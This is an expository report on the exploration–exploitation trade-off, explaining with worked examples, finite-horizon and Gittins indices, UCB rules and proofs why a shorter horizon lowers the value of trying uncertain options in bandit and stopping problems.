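# How a shrinking time horizon lowers optimal exploration in bandit and stopping problems

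## Exploring, exploiting and the time that remains

The exploration–exploitation trade-off arises when someone chooses repeatedly among options they only partly understand. A doctor may have a standard drug with a long record and a new one with almost none. A visitor to a town may have found one decent restaurant but not tried the one next door. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from it, while accepting a lower expected reward now. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present information. Statisticians, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all built models of the trade-off. In many of these models, under certain conditions, trying something uncertain becomes less worthwhile as fewer choices remain.

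A visitor on a two-week stay can return to a familiar restaurant or try the one next door. On the first evening, a bad meal next door spoils one evening, while a good one can improve the other thirteen. On the last evening, a good meal next door is still a good meal, but the discovery comes too late to affect another dinner. In problems of this kind, a discovery is useful only for later choices, so its value depends on how many remain. It is less obvious how strong this effect is, which conditions it needs, and how easily an observer can mistake something else for it.

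### Bandits, beliefs and stopping

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs, where the chooser sees only the payoff of the option they took. The options are called arms, after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. The usual example is a gambler facing several machines, each with an unknown payout rate, and trying to win as much money as possible. In the standard models, playing a machine does not change its payout rate, so only the gambler's knowledge carries over from one round to the next.

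Medicine was the original motivation for bandit problems and is still the clearest example. Berry (1976), in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, considered patients who arrive one at a time and each receive one of two treatments. The aim is to cure as many of them as possible. Each patient should get the treatment that appears superior, but also the one about which doctors will probably learn more. These goals conflict when the new, less familiar treatment looks somewhat worse than the standard one, but not when it already looks better.

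The horizon is the number of choices, or the amount of time, left in which the chooser can use information. In Berry's trial it is the number of patients still to come, but the horizon can extend past the end of the trial. If doctors will go on treating the same disease for decades, what they learn from the trial's last patient will still be useful, and a planner who counts only the enrolled patients has set the horizon too short.

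A belief is the probability distribution over an option's average payoff, given what the chooser has observed. Statisticians also call it the posterior, and they revise it after each observation using Bayes' theorem. Berry explained that a statistician without a belief can calculate how many successes a procedure would produce for each possible pair of true success rates, but can't use this to choose a procedure, because the best one depends on the unknown rates. Averaging the results over a belief about the rates makes the choice possible, but the answer then depends on the initial belief.

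The value of information is the expected gain from making later choices with a finding rather than without it, before subtracting what the chooser expects to lose by making the trial. A trial is worth making only if the gain exceeds that loss.

Stopping problems are closely related to bandit problems. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, described a chooser who at each stage can either stop and take a definite action or continue sampling for more information, where both sampling and taking the wrong action incur losses. An employer who interviews candidates until she hires one faces this kind of problem. The payoff in a stopping problem depends on the final decision, and sampling only reduces it, whereas every round of a bandit problem yields a payoff and there need not be a final decision.

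Bandit and stopping problems overlap when one arm of the bandit has a known payoff. Berry pointed out that the best plan for a clinical trial of this kind is to give the experimental treatment to patients in a first stage, then the standard treatment to everyone else. The first stage may have zero length or last the whole trial. The only decision is when to stop giving the experimental treatment.

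### Worth trying with three rounds left, not with two

A chooser has two options. The familiar one yields a reward of 0.6 every round. The untried one yields either 0.9 every round or 0.4 every round, and the chooser assigns a probability of 0.2 to the higher reward. One trial reveals which reward it yields.

On a single round, the untried option has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the known option's 0.6. After trying it, the chooser keeps whichever option is better, which yields 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.6 otherwise. The expected payoff is then 0.66 a round, 0.06 more than without the trial.

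| Rounds left | Stay with the familiar option | Try the other one first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.82 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.48 | +0.08 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.44 | +0.44 |

With two rounds left, the trial sacrifices 0.10 and gains only 0.06 in the one later round. With three rounds left, it gains 0.12 over two later rounds, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. The options and the chooser's belief about them are the same in every row of the table.

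The general pattern is roughly this:

net value of a trial ≈ (choices left after it) × (chance that the finding changes the choice) × (gain per choice if it does) − (expected cost of the trial)

Here the chance is 0.2 and the gain is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which multiply to give the 0.06 above. The horizon affects only the first factor, the number of later rounds. The other quantities depend on the payoffs and the chooser's beliefs, and they matter a good deal. If the chooser gives the better case a probability of only 0.1, the trial gives up 0.15 in expected payoff and adds 0.03 in each later round, so trying comes out ahead only when at least seven rounds remain, including the trial. At a probability of 0.4, the untried option has an expected payoff of exactly 0.6, so the trial gives up nothing and a single later round is enough to justify it. Above 0.4, the chooser should take the untried option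 even in the last round, because its expected payoff is higher. A short horizon is therefore a reason to avoid the uncertain option only when that option currently looks worse.

The timing of the trial also matters. Suppose that with three rounds left the chooser takes the familiar option first and tries the other in the second round. The expected total is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.66 = 1.76, which is lower than if the chooser tried the other option at once or never tried it. The chooser learns nothing from a round with the familiar option, and so reaches the next round with the same belief and less time to use what a trial might reveal. If the trial was not worth making before, it is even less worthwhile now. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved a much more general result. For a broad class of ways of weighting successive rounds, which they call regular, a chooser who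 has taken the known arm once should take it in every later round.

The formula includes "roughly" because one trial seldom shows for certain how good an option is. In a noisier version of the example, the untried option gives 1 or 0 in each round, with a 0.9 chance of a 1 in the good case and a 0.4 chance in the bad case. The averages are as before. But a single win now raises the probability of the good case only from 0.2 to 0.36, and the option's expected payoff only to 0.58, still below the familiar option's 0.6. With one round left after the trial, the chooser would return to the familiar option whatever the result, so the information would have no value. It takes at least two wins in a row to make the untried option look better. Working back from the last round shows that a first trial is now worthwhile with six rounds left but not with five, whereas the fully revealing trial needed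 three. Exploration needs a longer horizon when evidence is noisy because the chooser has to make several observations before they can change a choice.

### Less left to learn, or less time left

In most sequences of choices, people explore more at the start than towards the end. This pattern can have two different causes, which writers often fail to distinguish.

Exploration can decline because the chooser has learned something or because fewer rounds remain. In the three-round example, the chooser tries the new option in the first round and never explores again, because that trial settles which option is better. This is a learning effect, since the change in belief changes the behaviour, and the chooser would act the same way with a thousand rounds left. A chooser who knows just as little as this one did at the start, but has only two rounds left, does not explore at all. This is the horizon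 effect, in which having fewer choices left changes behaviour while the belief stays fixed. The claim that a shrinking horizon lowers optimal exploration concerns only the horizon effect.

Exploration can decline even without a deadline. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, the statistician Herbert Robbins (1952) imagined a player who may toss either of two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for each head. The player fixes in advance two sparse lists of tosses, say the 1st, 10th, 100th and so on for coin A and the 2nd, 20th, 200th and so on for coin B, and uses the listed coin on those tosses whatever has happened so far. On every other toss, the player uses the coin with the better average. Robbins showed that the average payoff per toss approaches that of the better coin. The compulsory tosses take up a smaller and smaller share of play, even though the game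 never ends.

The same paper also shows the horizon effect in a different setting. An experimenter has a fixed number n of observations with which to estimate the difference between the averages of two populations. The best split depends on how variable each population is, which the experimenter does not know but could find out by first taking m observations from each. If m is small, the experimenter learns too little about the variability, but if m is large, the remaining n − 2m observations may be too few to make full use of what was learned. Robbins thought this dilemma characteristic of all sequential design problems.

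In an ordinary sequence of choices, each round adds an observation and leaves one fewer future choice, so the effects of learning and of a shrinking horizon occur together. A decline in exploration over time is therefore weak evidence that people are attending to the horizon. Testing for this requires comparing choices made with the same beliefs at different horizons, and psychologists have since designed experiments that do so.

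Learning can also make exploration worthwhile, even when less time remains. In the noisy version of the example, a chooser who has seen nothing should not start exploring with five rounds left. If that chooser sees one win for free, exploring is worthwhile with only two rounds left, because the unfamiliar option now looks just 0.02 worse than the familiar one and a second win would put it ahead. A long enough horizon can also outweigh discouraging results. Berry observed that the best plan may keep giving the experimental treatment through an arbitrarily long run of failures, if enough patients are still to come and the belief leaves some chance that the treatment is better. He called this a difficulty rather than a recommendation, and noted that giving later patients progressively less weight removes it.

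### Where the problem came from

Thompson (1933) first stated the two-armed problem in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, according to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), a survey of the field's history. Thompson worked in the pathology department at Yale and came to the question through research planning. He saw no objection to using data to guide action before more could be collected, however little there was, and he thought this would matter most where data accumulate slowly or the individuals being treated are valuable.

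Little followed in print for nearly two decades. Jacko collects several recollections by the mathematician Peter Whittle that Allied analysts worked on the problem during the Second World War and found it so exhausting that somebody proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Robbins posed the problem again in his 1952 paper, apparently unaware of Thompson's work. He thought it represented in simplified form "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". He said that the optimum solutions were not known and offered some rules that do reasonably well. In one, the player keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails. In the long run this player loses at most about 17 cents a toss compared with knowing the better coin, while a player who picks a coin at random and stays with it can lose up to 50 cents. Neither rule takes account of how many tosses remain. The National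 Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Robbins, credits him with creating this area of research between 1951 and 1956, which reflects his influence but somewhat understates Thompson's contribution.

The horizon became prominent in 1956, in two papers that treat it differently. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin (1956), in *On Sequential Designs for Maximizing the Sum of n Observations*, gave n rounds equal weight and later rounds none. They were also the first to write of a "two-armed bandit", meaning a special case where the player knows the two success rates but not which arm has which. Berry reports that the best plan in this case is to choose the arm currently more likely to be better, as if each round were the last, so the number of rounds left has no effect. The other paper was by Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, the technique of solving such problems backwards from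 the end. He reduced the weight on each successive round by a constant factor, so that the process has no last round but the distant future counts for little.

Researchers have mostly followed one or the other of these routes since. Jacko describes both as ways of setting how much learning should count against earning, the first through the horizon and the second through the discount factor, which is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. On either route, much of the later theory reduces an uncertain option to a single number called its index, which is the sure payoff per round that would be just as good as being able to try the option.

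## The value of a trial when a known number of choices is left

An uncertain option's index is easiest to understand in a small case that can be solved by hand. The chooser has one uncertain option, one sure payoff and a known number of rounds left. The uncertain option pays 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss) in each round. The chooser starts with a uniform belief about the chance of a win, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

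By Bayes' theorem, for a chooser who began with this belief and has seen w wins and l losses, the expected payoff of the next round is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). This value is 1/2 before any observation, 2/3 after one win, 1/3 after one loss and 3/4 after two wins.

### Working back from the last round

Suppose one option pays a sure 0.57 a round. Exploration has no value in the last round, so the chooser takes the option with the higher expected payoff. With no observations, that is the sure option, because the uncertain one has an expected payoff of 0.5.

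With two rounds left, a trial has an expected payoff of 0.5. If it wins, which happens half the time, the option's expected payoff rises to 0.667 and the chooser stays with it. If it loses, the chooser switches to the sure payoff of 0.57. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.57 = 1.118. Taking the sure payoff twice gives 1.14, so the trial is not worth making.

With three rounds left, the chooser first has to work out what to do in the last two rounds after each possible result.

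- After a win, the option has an expected payoff of 0.667. A second win, which has probability 2/3, raises this to 0.75, and a loss takes it back to 0.5, in which case the chooser prefers 0.57. Playing on is therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.57 = 1.357, more than the sure 1.14.
- After a loss, the option has an expected payoff of 0.333, and even a win in the next round would only bring it back to 0.5. Playing on is worth 0.333 + 0.57 = 0.903, so the chooser takes the sure 1.14.

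The first trial is then worth 0.5 + ½ × 1.357 + ½ × 1.14 = 1.748, while three sure payoffs add up to 1.71. The chooser should therefore try the uncertain option with three rounds left but not with two.

### The index as a ratio

This calculation has to be repeated for every sure payoff, which the finite-horizon index avoids. For a given belief and number of rounds left, the index is the sure payoff that is just as good as being able to try the option. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, describes the same number as a price. A player may pay a fixed fee for each play, up to a maximum number of plays, and may quit at any time. The index is the fee above which starting is not worthwhile. It is usually named after John Gittins, but Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, remarks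 that it could just as well be named after Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, who used such an index in 1956.

There is a convenient way to compute it. A round with the sure payoff teaches nothing, so the chooser can leave all such rounds until the end without changing the expected total. A plan is then just a rule for when to give up on the uncertain option, after at least one round and at most m, where m is the number of rounds left. Suppose that under some plan the uncertain option yields an expected total of R over an expected N rounds. The other m − N rounds each yield the sure payoff λ, so:

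- the plan yields R + λ(m − N)
- the sure payoff alone yields λm

The plan is better when R is greater than λN, or in other words when R/N is greater than λ. The highest sure payoff that any plan can match is therefore the highest ratio R/N:

index with m rounds left = the largest value, over all plans of 1 to m rounds, of (expected payoff from the uncertain option) ÷ (expected number of rounds spent on it)

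With one round left there is only one plan, and the index is ½ ÷ 1 = 1/2.

With two rounds left, the best plan is to play once and continue only after a win. The first round has an expected payoff of 1/2. The second is played with probability 1/2 and then has an expected payoff of 2/3, so it adds 1/3. The total expected payoff is 5/6 and the expected number of rounds is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the index is (5/6) ÷ (3/2) = 5/9. The ratio is only 1/2 for always stopping after one round or always playing both, and 4/9 for continuing only after a loss.

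With three rounds left, the best plan is to stop at the first loss. The chooser reaches the second round with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The expected payoffs from the three rounds are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, which add up to 13/12. The expected number of rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, so the index is (13/12) ÷ (11/6) = 13/22, or about 0.591. Playing both remaining rounds after a first-round win, even if the second round is a loss, gives a lower index of 7/12, or about 0.583.

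| Rounds left | Expected payoff | Expected rounds played | Index | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 5/9 = 0.556 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 13/12 | 11/6 | 13/22 = 0.591 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 77/60 | 25/12 | 77/125 = 0.616 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 89/60 | 7/3 | 89/140 = 0.636 | 0.136 |

The exploration bonus is the amount by which the index exceeds the option's expected payoff, which is 1/2 in every row. The sure payoff of 0.57 lies between 5/9 and 13/22, the indices with two and three rounds left, so the trial first becomes worthwhile at three rounds. The same method applies to the first example in this report, where the untried option paid either 0.9 or 0.4 and one trial revealed which. Its index is 0.5 with one round left, 0.567 with two and 0.614 with three, so it first exceeds the familiar option's 0.6 at three.

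The best plan allows more losses as the horizon lengthens. With five rounds left, a chooser who wins three times and then loses should still play the last round, because the option's expected payoff is 2/3 and the index is only 0.636. The stricter plan of stopping at the first loss gives a lower bound on the index. Under a uniform belief, the chooser reaches round k with probability 1/k, and both reaches and wins it with probability 1/(k + 1). Summed over 100 rounds, these probabilities give a ratio of expected wins to expected rounds played of 0.81. With 100 rounds left, a chooser should therefore try a completely unknown option even when the alternative is a sure 0.8 a round. The ratio rises very slowly towards 1 as the number of rounds grows.

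### Why more rounds never lower the index

The ratio gives a short proof that, for a fixed belief, the index never falls as the horizon grows. A chooser with m + 1 rounds left can follow the best plan for m rounds and take the sure payoff in the extra round. This leaves the plan's ratio unchanged, because the ratio counts only the rounds spent on the uncertain option. The best plan for m + 1 rounds must do at least as well, so the index with m + 1 rounds left is at least as high as the index with m.

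The proof does not depend on yes/no payoffs or a uniform belief, because the horizon only limits how long a plan may last, and allowing longer plans cannot make the best available plan worse. The index can stay level as the horizon grows, as it does for an option whose payoff the chooser already knows. In the yes/no example, it rises with every added round because there is always a run of wins after which the expected payoff of one more round exceeds the current index.

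The result implies that a chooser with a given belief should require better prospects before trying an uncertain option when fewer rounds remain. The index doesn't necessarily fall from round to round in actual play, because each trial also changes the belief.

| What the chooser has seen | 1 round left | 2 rounds left | 3 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.591 |
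| One win | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.723 |

Within each row the index falls as time runs out, but playing a round changes the row as well as the column. If someone with three rounds left wins the first, the index rises from 0.591 to 0.700. It would have risen to 0.723 with three rounds still to play, so the shorter horizon lowered it by 0.023. If they lose the first round, the index drops to 0.375. Nearly all of that drop comes from the loss, since the index would have been 0.400 with three rounds still to play.

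Under this result, a chooser may still try a new option late. With two unknown options, a chooser may begin with the one that looks better and try the other only after several disappointments. The threshold for trying the second option falls throughout, but the first option's prospects fall faster.

### Most of the decline comes near the end

A yes/no model is too simple for many payoffs. Lattimore studied options whose payoffs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1 around an unknown average. The chooser's belief about that average is also normal, with mean ν and variance σ². In this model the exploration bonus does not depend on ν, so raising every payoff by 10 raises the index by 10 and leaves the bonus unchanged.

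Lattimore wrote the index as

index = ν + √(2σ² log β)

and proved that, with m rounds left,

c × min{ m/(log m)^1.5 , mσ²/(log mσ²)^0.5 } ≤ β ≤ m/(log m)^1.5

where c is a fixed positive number, the logarithms are natural, and any logarithm below 1 counts as 1. When m is large, the upper and lower limits on β differ only by a constant factor. So β is roughly the number of rounds left, somewhat reduced, and the bonus grows like the square root of its logarithm.

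The logarithm comes from the shape of the bell curve. Suppose the uncertain option looks worse than the sure payoff by an amount D. The chance that it is really better shrinks roughly like exp(−D²/2σ²) as D grows. A trial is worthwhile only if enough rounds are left to make up for such a small chance, so m has to be at least of the order of exp(D²/2σ²). The largest gap at which a trial is still worthwhile is therefore about √(2σ² log m). The proof of the upper limit uses a version of this reasoning. It considers a chooser who does better than any real plan allows, playing all m rounds if the option is really better than the sure payoff and wasting only one round if it is much worse. For the lower limit, Lattimore constructed a real plan in which the chooser gives up once the average payoff so far is clearly too low. Under this plan, the chooser plays at least half the rounds on average when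 the option is good and usually gives up early when it is bad.

For practical use Lattimore set c to one quarter, which fitted the exact values well. With σ² = 1, the resulting formula gives a bonus of about 3.0 with 10,000 rounds left, 2.8 with 5,000, 2.3 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 100. In the last round the bonus is zero. The bonus therefore falls by only 0.2 over the first 5,000 rounds but by 1.4, almost half of the total, over the last hundred. These figures are approximate, and the formula is unreliable for very short horizons. It gives no bonus with ten rounds left, although the exact bonus is already 0.195 with two. Without the correction to m, the bonus with 10,000 rounds left would be 4.3 instead of 3.0.

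A chooser who starts with no opinion has a belief with variance 1 after one payoff and 1/2 after two. With 10,000 rounds left, the second observation lowers the bonus from 3.0 to about 2.1, a much larger drop than losing 5,000 of those rounds would cause. Early in a long sequence, then, learning causes nearly all the decline in the bonus of an option that someone keeps choosing, and the shrinking horizon has a large effect only near the end.

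### Several unknown options

The index rule for choosing among several unknown options is to calculate an index for each and choose the highest. This rule is optimal when a chooser compares one unknown option with a sure payoff, because the index is defined by that comparison. Gittins proved that it is also optimal for any number of options if play never ends and the chooser discounts future payoffs at a constant rate. With a fixed number of equally weighted rounds, it is not optimal in general. Berry and Fristedt showed in their 1985 book on bandit problems that constant discounting is essentially necessary and gave counterexamples with yes/no payoffs. A 2012 paper that Kaufmann co-wrote mistakenly claimed that the finite-horizon rule was optimal, and Lattimore corrected it.

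Gittins's proof requires an unused option to stay unchanged until the chooser returns to it. As Jacko explains, a deadline violates this condition because the number of rounds left affects every option, including unused ones, whose indices fall every round.

Lattimore gives an example with two rounds and two options with normal payoffs. The belief about option A has mean 0 and variance 1, while the belief about option B has a higher mean but a variance of only 1/2. A's index is 0.195, and B's index is B's mean plus 0.113. Following the index rule therefore means picking B first whenever its mean is above about 0.082, but solving the full problem shows that B is the better first choice only if its mean is above about 0.116.

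If B has a mean of 0.1, which lies between these two thresholds, choosing A first and then the better-looking option yields 0.335 on average, while choosing B first yields 0.318. The index rule goes wrong because it treats A as equivalent to a sure 0.195 in both rounds. If the chooser starts with B and is disappointed, A is available only for the last round, when it is worth just its expected payoff of 0. If the chooser starts with A, the fallback is B, which is still worth 0.1. With little time left, starting with the more uncertain option is better because it loses more value by waiting.

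The loss is about 5% in this example, which Lattimore constructed to show that the rule can fail. In simulations, the rule does very well. Kaufmann simulated a million games with two yes/no options and uniform beliefs, for horizons up to 70 rounds. She compared the index rule with the exact optimum by their average shortfall from a player who always picks the better option. The rule was a good approximation, though she reported the comparison as a graph and not as a percentage. She also cites a 1999 study by Ginebra and Clayton that found the rule very close to optimal for various beliefs and short horizons. Lattimore ran a similar comparison with normal payoffs over 2,000 rounds and found the rule and the optimum almost indistinguishable. All of these tests used two options, so they don't show how close the rule comes to the optimum with many.

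Jacko's computations address whether the approximation is needed. He computed the exact optimum for two yes/no options and up to 4,440 rounds on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, although many researchers had believed it was out of reach beyond about 100 rounds. His main comparisons covered several simpler rules but not the finite-horizon index rule, so his results do not measure how much that rule loses. For two options, the index rule saves little computation until the horizon reaches about 1,000 rounds. It saves more when there are more options, because the chooser can calculate each index separately, whereas the exact solution has to cover every combination of beliefs about all the options.

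A poor starting belief can mislead both methods. In Lattimore's model, the harm becomes negligible if the horizon is long enough, but it can be large at shorter horizons. Ordinary forecasting corrects such errors faster, because the data arrive whatever the forecaster believes. In a bandit problem, a chooser who underestimates an option seldom tries it, and so seldom sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. The exact optimum gives the best average result over the success rates the chooser thinks possible, but not necessarily the best result for each one. In Jacko's results, a simpler rule that looks only one observation ahead did better than the exact optimum when the true success rates were 0.1 and 0.3.

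### Upper confidence bounds

Computer scientists more often use a different family of rules, whose exploration bonus moves in the opposite direction as time passes. These are the upper-confidence-bound rules, or UCB. In the standard version, a chooser tries every option once and afterwards picks the one with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(α log t / k)

where t is the number of the current round, k is how often the chooser has picked that option, and α is a constant, usually 2. The sum is an optimistic estimate: the top of the range that the evidence still allows for the option's true average. Choosing an option raises k and shrinks its bonus. While the chooser leaves an option alone, k stays the same and log t keeps growing, so its bonus increases.

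The difference from the finite-horizon index is large near a deadline. One example is an option in a 10,000-round game with normal payoffs that the chooser has picked ten times and not since. The last column uses Lattimore's approximate formula, except for the final zero, which is exact.

| Round | Rounds left, including this one | UCB bonus | Finite-horizon bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,901 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
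| 1,000 | 9,001 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| 9,001 | 1,000 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| 9,901 | 100 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.36 | 0 |

The two bonuses are almost equal in round 100. The UCB bonus is highest in the last round, even though the result of that choice can't improve any later one.

UCB's growing bonus suits the problem its designers started from, which was Robbins's endless game. Jacko notes that a chooser in that game has to try every option infinitely often to be sure of finding the best one. If the best option had an unlucky start and its bonus stayed the same, the chooser might abandon it for good and lose a little in every later round. A growing bonus guarantees that the chooser will come back to it. Because the logarithm grows slowly, these visits become rarer, as Robbins's compulsory tosses do.

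The logarithm of t also has a statistical basis. In the theory that Tze Leung Lai and Robbins published in 1985, the upper bound at round t has an error rate of about 1/t. The longer the game has lasted, the smaller the risk the chooser should take of wrongly rejecting the best option. The chooser does not need to know when the game will end, so the rule works whether play stops after a hundred rounds or a million. Computer scientists call such rules "anytime" rules.

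The finite-horizon index has a similar form, with a different quantity inside the logarithm. Kaufmann points out that, when many rounds remain, it is approximately a UCB rule with t replaced by the number of rounds left divided by k. A UCB rule uses the time already played as a guess at the time left, which is reasonable when the chooser has no idea when play will end but poor when the chooser has a deadline.

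In experiments, rules that ignore the deadline do worse than rules that use it. Jacko tested UCB rules against the exact optimum for two yes/no options whose success rates differed by 0.2, over 120 to 2,400 rounds. Compared with always picking the better option, the standard versions had a shortfall five to ten times as large as the optimum's. Part of this gap arises because the standard bonus is larger than it needs to be. After Jacko cut the bonus parameter α from 2 to 0.18, the shortfall was only 20% to 100% greater than the optimum's. Lattimore compared the finite-horizon index rule with standard UCB on two, five and ten options with normal payoffs, over 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, and the index rule did significantly better. He attributes part of the advantage of rules that use the horizon to their vanishing bonus, which leads to more exploitation as the end approaches.

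The finite-horizon index has the opposite weakness, since calculating it requires a known number of rounds. Lattimore suggests that a chooser who does not know the horizon could place a prior on it, and notes that an exponential prior leads back to discounting at a constant rate.

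## Discounting, uncertain deadlines and the Gittins index

Many choosers don't know how many rounds they have left. The simplest model of this supposes that after every round there is the same chance, γ, that another round follows. The discount factor is then this chance of survival. With γ = 0.9, a payoff two rounds away counts for 0.81 of its size, because the chooser has an 81% chance of being there to collect it. The expected number of rounds left, counting the present one, is

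1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 10 at a factor of 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The chance that the process ends after the present round, 1 − γ, is the hazard rate, and in this model it never changes.

The same arithmetic applies to a chooser who is certain of further rounds but values each one less than the last. If the chooser discounts later rounds and is also uncertain of reaching them, the two factors multiply, so a 0.95 chance of reaching the next round and a discount factor of 0.95 give a combined factor of about 0.90.

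### The index and the theorem

The Gittins index is the same ratio as the finite-horizon index, except that each round now counts in proportion to the chance of reaching it:

Gittins index = the largest value, over all plans for when to stop after at least one round, of (expected discounted payoff from the option) ÷ (expected discounted number of rounds spent on it)

Edwards (2019) notes in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* that, with a constant discount factor, the index depends on what the chooser believes about the option and not on the number of rounds played so far.

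The exploration bonus, which Gittins and Wang (1992) call the index's learning component in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, can be large enough to change which option is best to choose. Richard Weber's lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, reproduce a table of indices for yes/no options at a discount factor of 0.9. An option with one win and two losses has an index of 0.5163, and one with five wins and six losses has an index of 0.5156. Under a uniform starting belief, their expected payoffs are 0.40 and 0.46. The chooser should take the first option despite its lower expected payoff, because three observations leave a greater chance than eleven that an option is much better than it looks.

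The theorem that made the index famous concerns a chooser with any number of options. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, set out the features of the problem that it relies on:

- The chooser plays one option at a time and has no influence on how it develops while in play.
- Every other option stays exactly as it was.
- The payoff depends only on the option in play.

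The options must also be independent, so that playing one gives no information about another, and the discount factor must be constant. Under these conditions, always choosing the option with the highest Gittins index maximizes the expected discounted payoff.

If each of ten options can be in any of 100 states of belief, a direct solution has to cover 100¹⁰ combinations. The theorem reduces this to ten separate problems with 100 states each. John Gittins and D. M. Jones presented the result at a statisticians' meeting in Budapest in 1972, and it surprised experts in the field. Weber retells Peter Whittle's story about an eminent colleague who was asked what he would say if told that the problem had been solved. The colleague replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved.

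### A proof by fair charges

The Gittins index theorem has many proofs. Frostig and Weiss (2016) compare four in *Four proofs of Gittins’ multiarmed bandit theorem*, including Gittins's original, which exchanges the order of plays. The easiest to follow is Weber's (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, and his slides outline it.

The Gittins index of an option is the highest fee per play at which a gambler with only that option would still agree to start. Weber calls this the fair charge. At that fee, the gambler's best plan has an expected profit of zero, and the gambler keeps playing until poor results push the option's index below the fee.

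Suppose that whenever this happens, the casino cuts the fee to the option's new index, so that playing on is again just worthwhile. Weber calls this fee the prevailing charge. It is the lowest index the option has had so far, so it never rises. A player who pays it can at best break even on average.

With several options, the gambler pays the prevailing charge of whichever one they play. They still can't expect a profit, because an overall profit would require a profit on at least one option. Any plan's expected discounted payoff is therefore at most its expected discounted charges.

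It remains to find the plan with the largest total discounted charges. Each option has its own sequence of charges, which never rises. Leaving an option unplayed for a while doesn't change its sequence. In Weber's example, one option's charges are 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another's are 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Earlier payments count for more, so merging the two lists in descending order gives the largest total: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2.

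A gambler who always plays the option with the highest index pays the charges in this order, and breaks even because they never leave an option while its index is above its charge. Their expected payoff therefore equals the largest expected total of charges any plan could produce. No plan's expected payoff can exceed its expected charges, so no plan does better.

### How the index rises with the discount factor

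A higher discount factor means a longer expected horizon, and for a fixed belief it never lowers the index. The proof resembles the one for a known number of rounds. Suppose the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The chooser can reproduce any plan for 0.9 by also abandoning the option at random after each round, with probability 1 − 0.9/0.95, or about 5%. The chance of reaching each later round is then the same as before, and so is the ratio. This randomized plan is a mixture of plans without the added randomness, and its ratio is an average of theirs, so at least one of them has a ratio as high.

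For an untested yes/no option with a uniform belief about its success rate, stopping at the first loss gives a lower limit on the Gittins index. With discount factor γ, this limit is 1/γ − 1/ln(1/(1 − γ)).

For the upper limit, suppose that a single trial revealed the option's exact chance of a win. With a sure alternative of λ, the trial gives up λ − ½ now. In each later round it adds (1 − λ)²/2 on average, because the chance of a win exceeds λ with probability 1 − λ, and then by (1 − λ)/2 on average. Writing H for the expected number of rounds left, including the present one, the gain and the loss balance when

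λ = √H / (1 + √H)

Real trials are less informative, so the true index is lower.

| Discount factor | Expected rounds left | Stop at first loss | Gittins index | One trial reveals all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.612 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.760 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.719 | 0.76 | 0.817 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.793 | 0.87 | 0.909 |

The index at 0.75 comes from Gittins's 1979 table, which the Statistics.com entry *Gittens Index* (2019) quotes, and the one at 0.90 from Weber's slides. Those at 0.95 and 0.99 are numerical solutions of the equation that Edwards gives for yes/no options, not entries from a published table. With p for the chance of a win on present evidence, the equation is

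V = the larger of 0 and p − λ + γ × [p × V after a win + (1 − p) × V after a loss]

V is the expected advantage of being able to play the uncertain option rather than taking λ permanently, and the index is the lowest λ at which V is zero. To find it, one guesses a λ, calculates V by working back from a distant round, and narrows the range for λ according to whether V is positive. Edwards's software computed the indices of 5,151 different beliefs to an accuracy of 0.0001 in just over four minutes, which should dispel the index's reputation for being impractical to calculate.

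The index exceeds the figure for stopping at the first loss because the best plan tolerates a few losses. At a discount factor of 0.9, the chooser should continue as long as the option's index stays above its starting value of 0.703. A win followed by a loss brings the index to 0.635, so the chooser quits. Two wins followed by a loss leave it at 0.707, just enough to continue. With two losses, the chooser needs at least five wins to continue.

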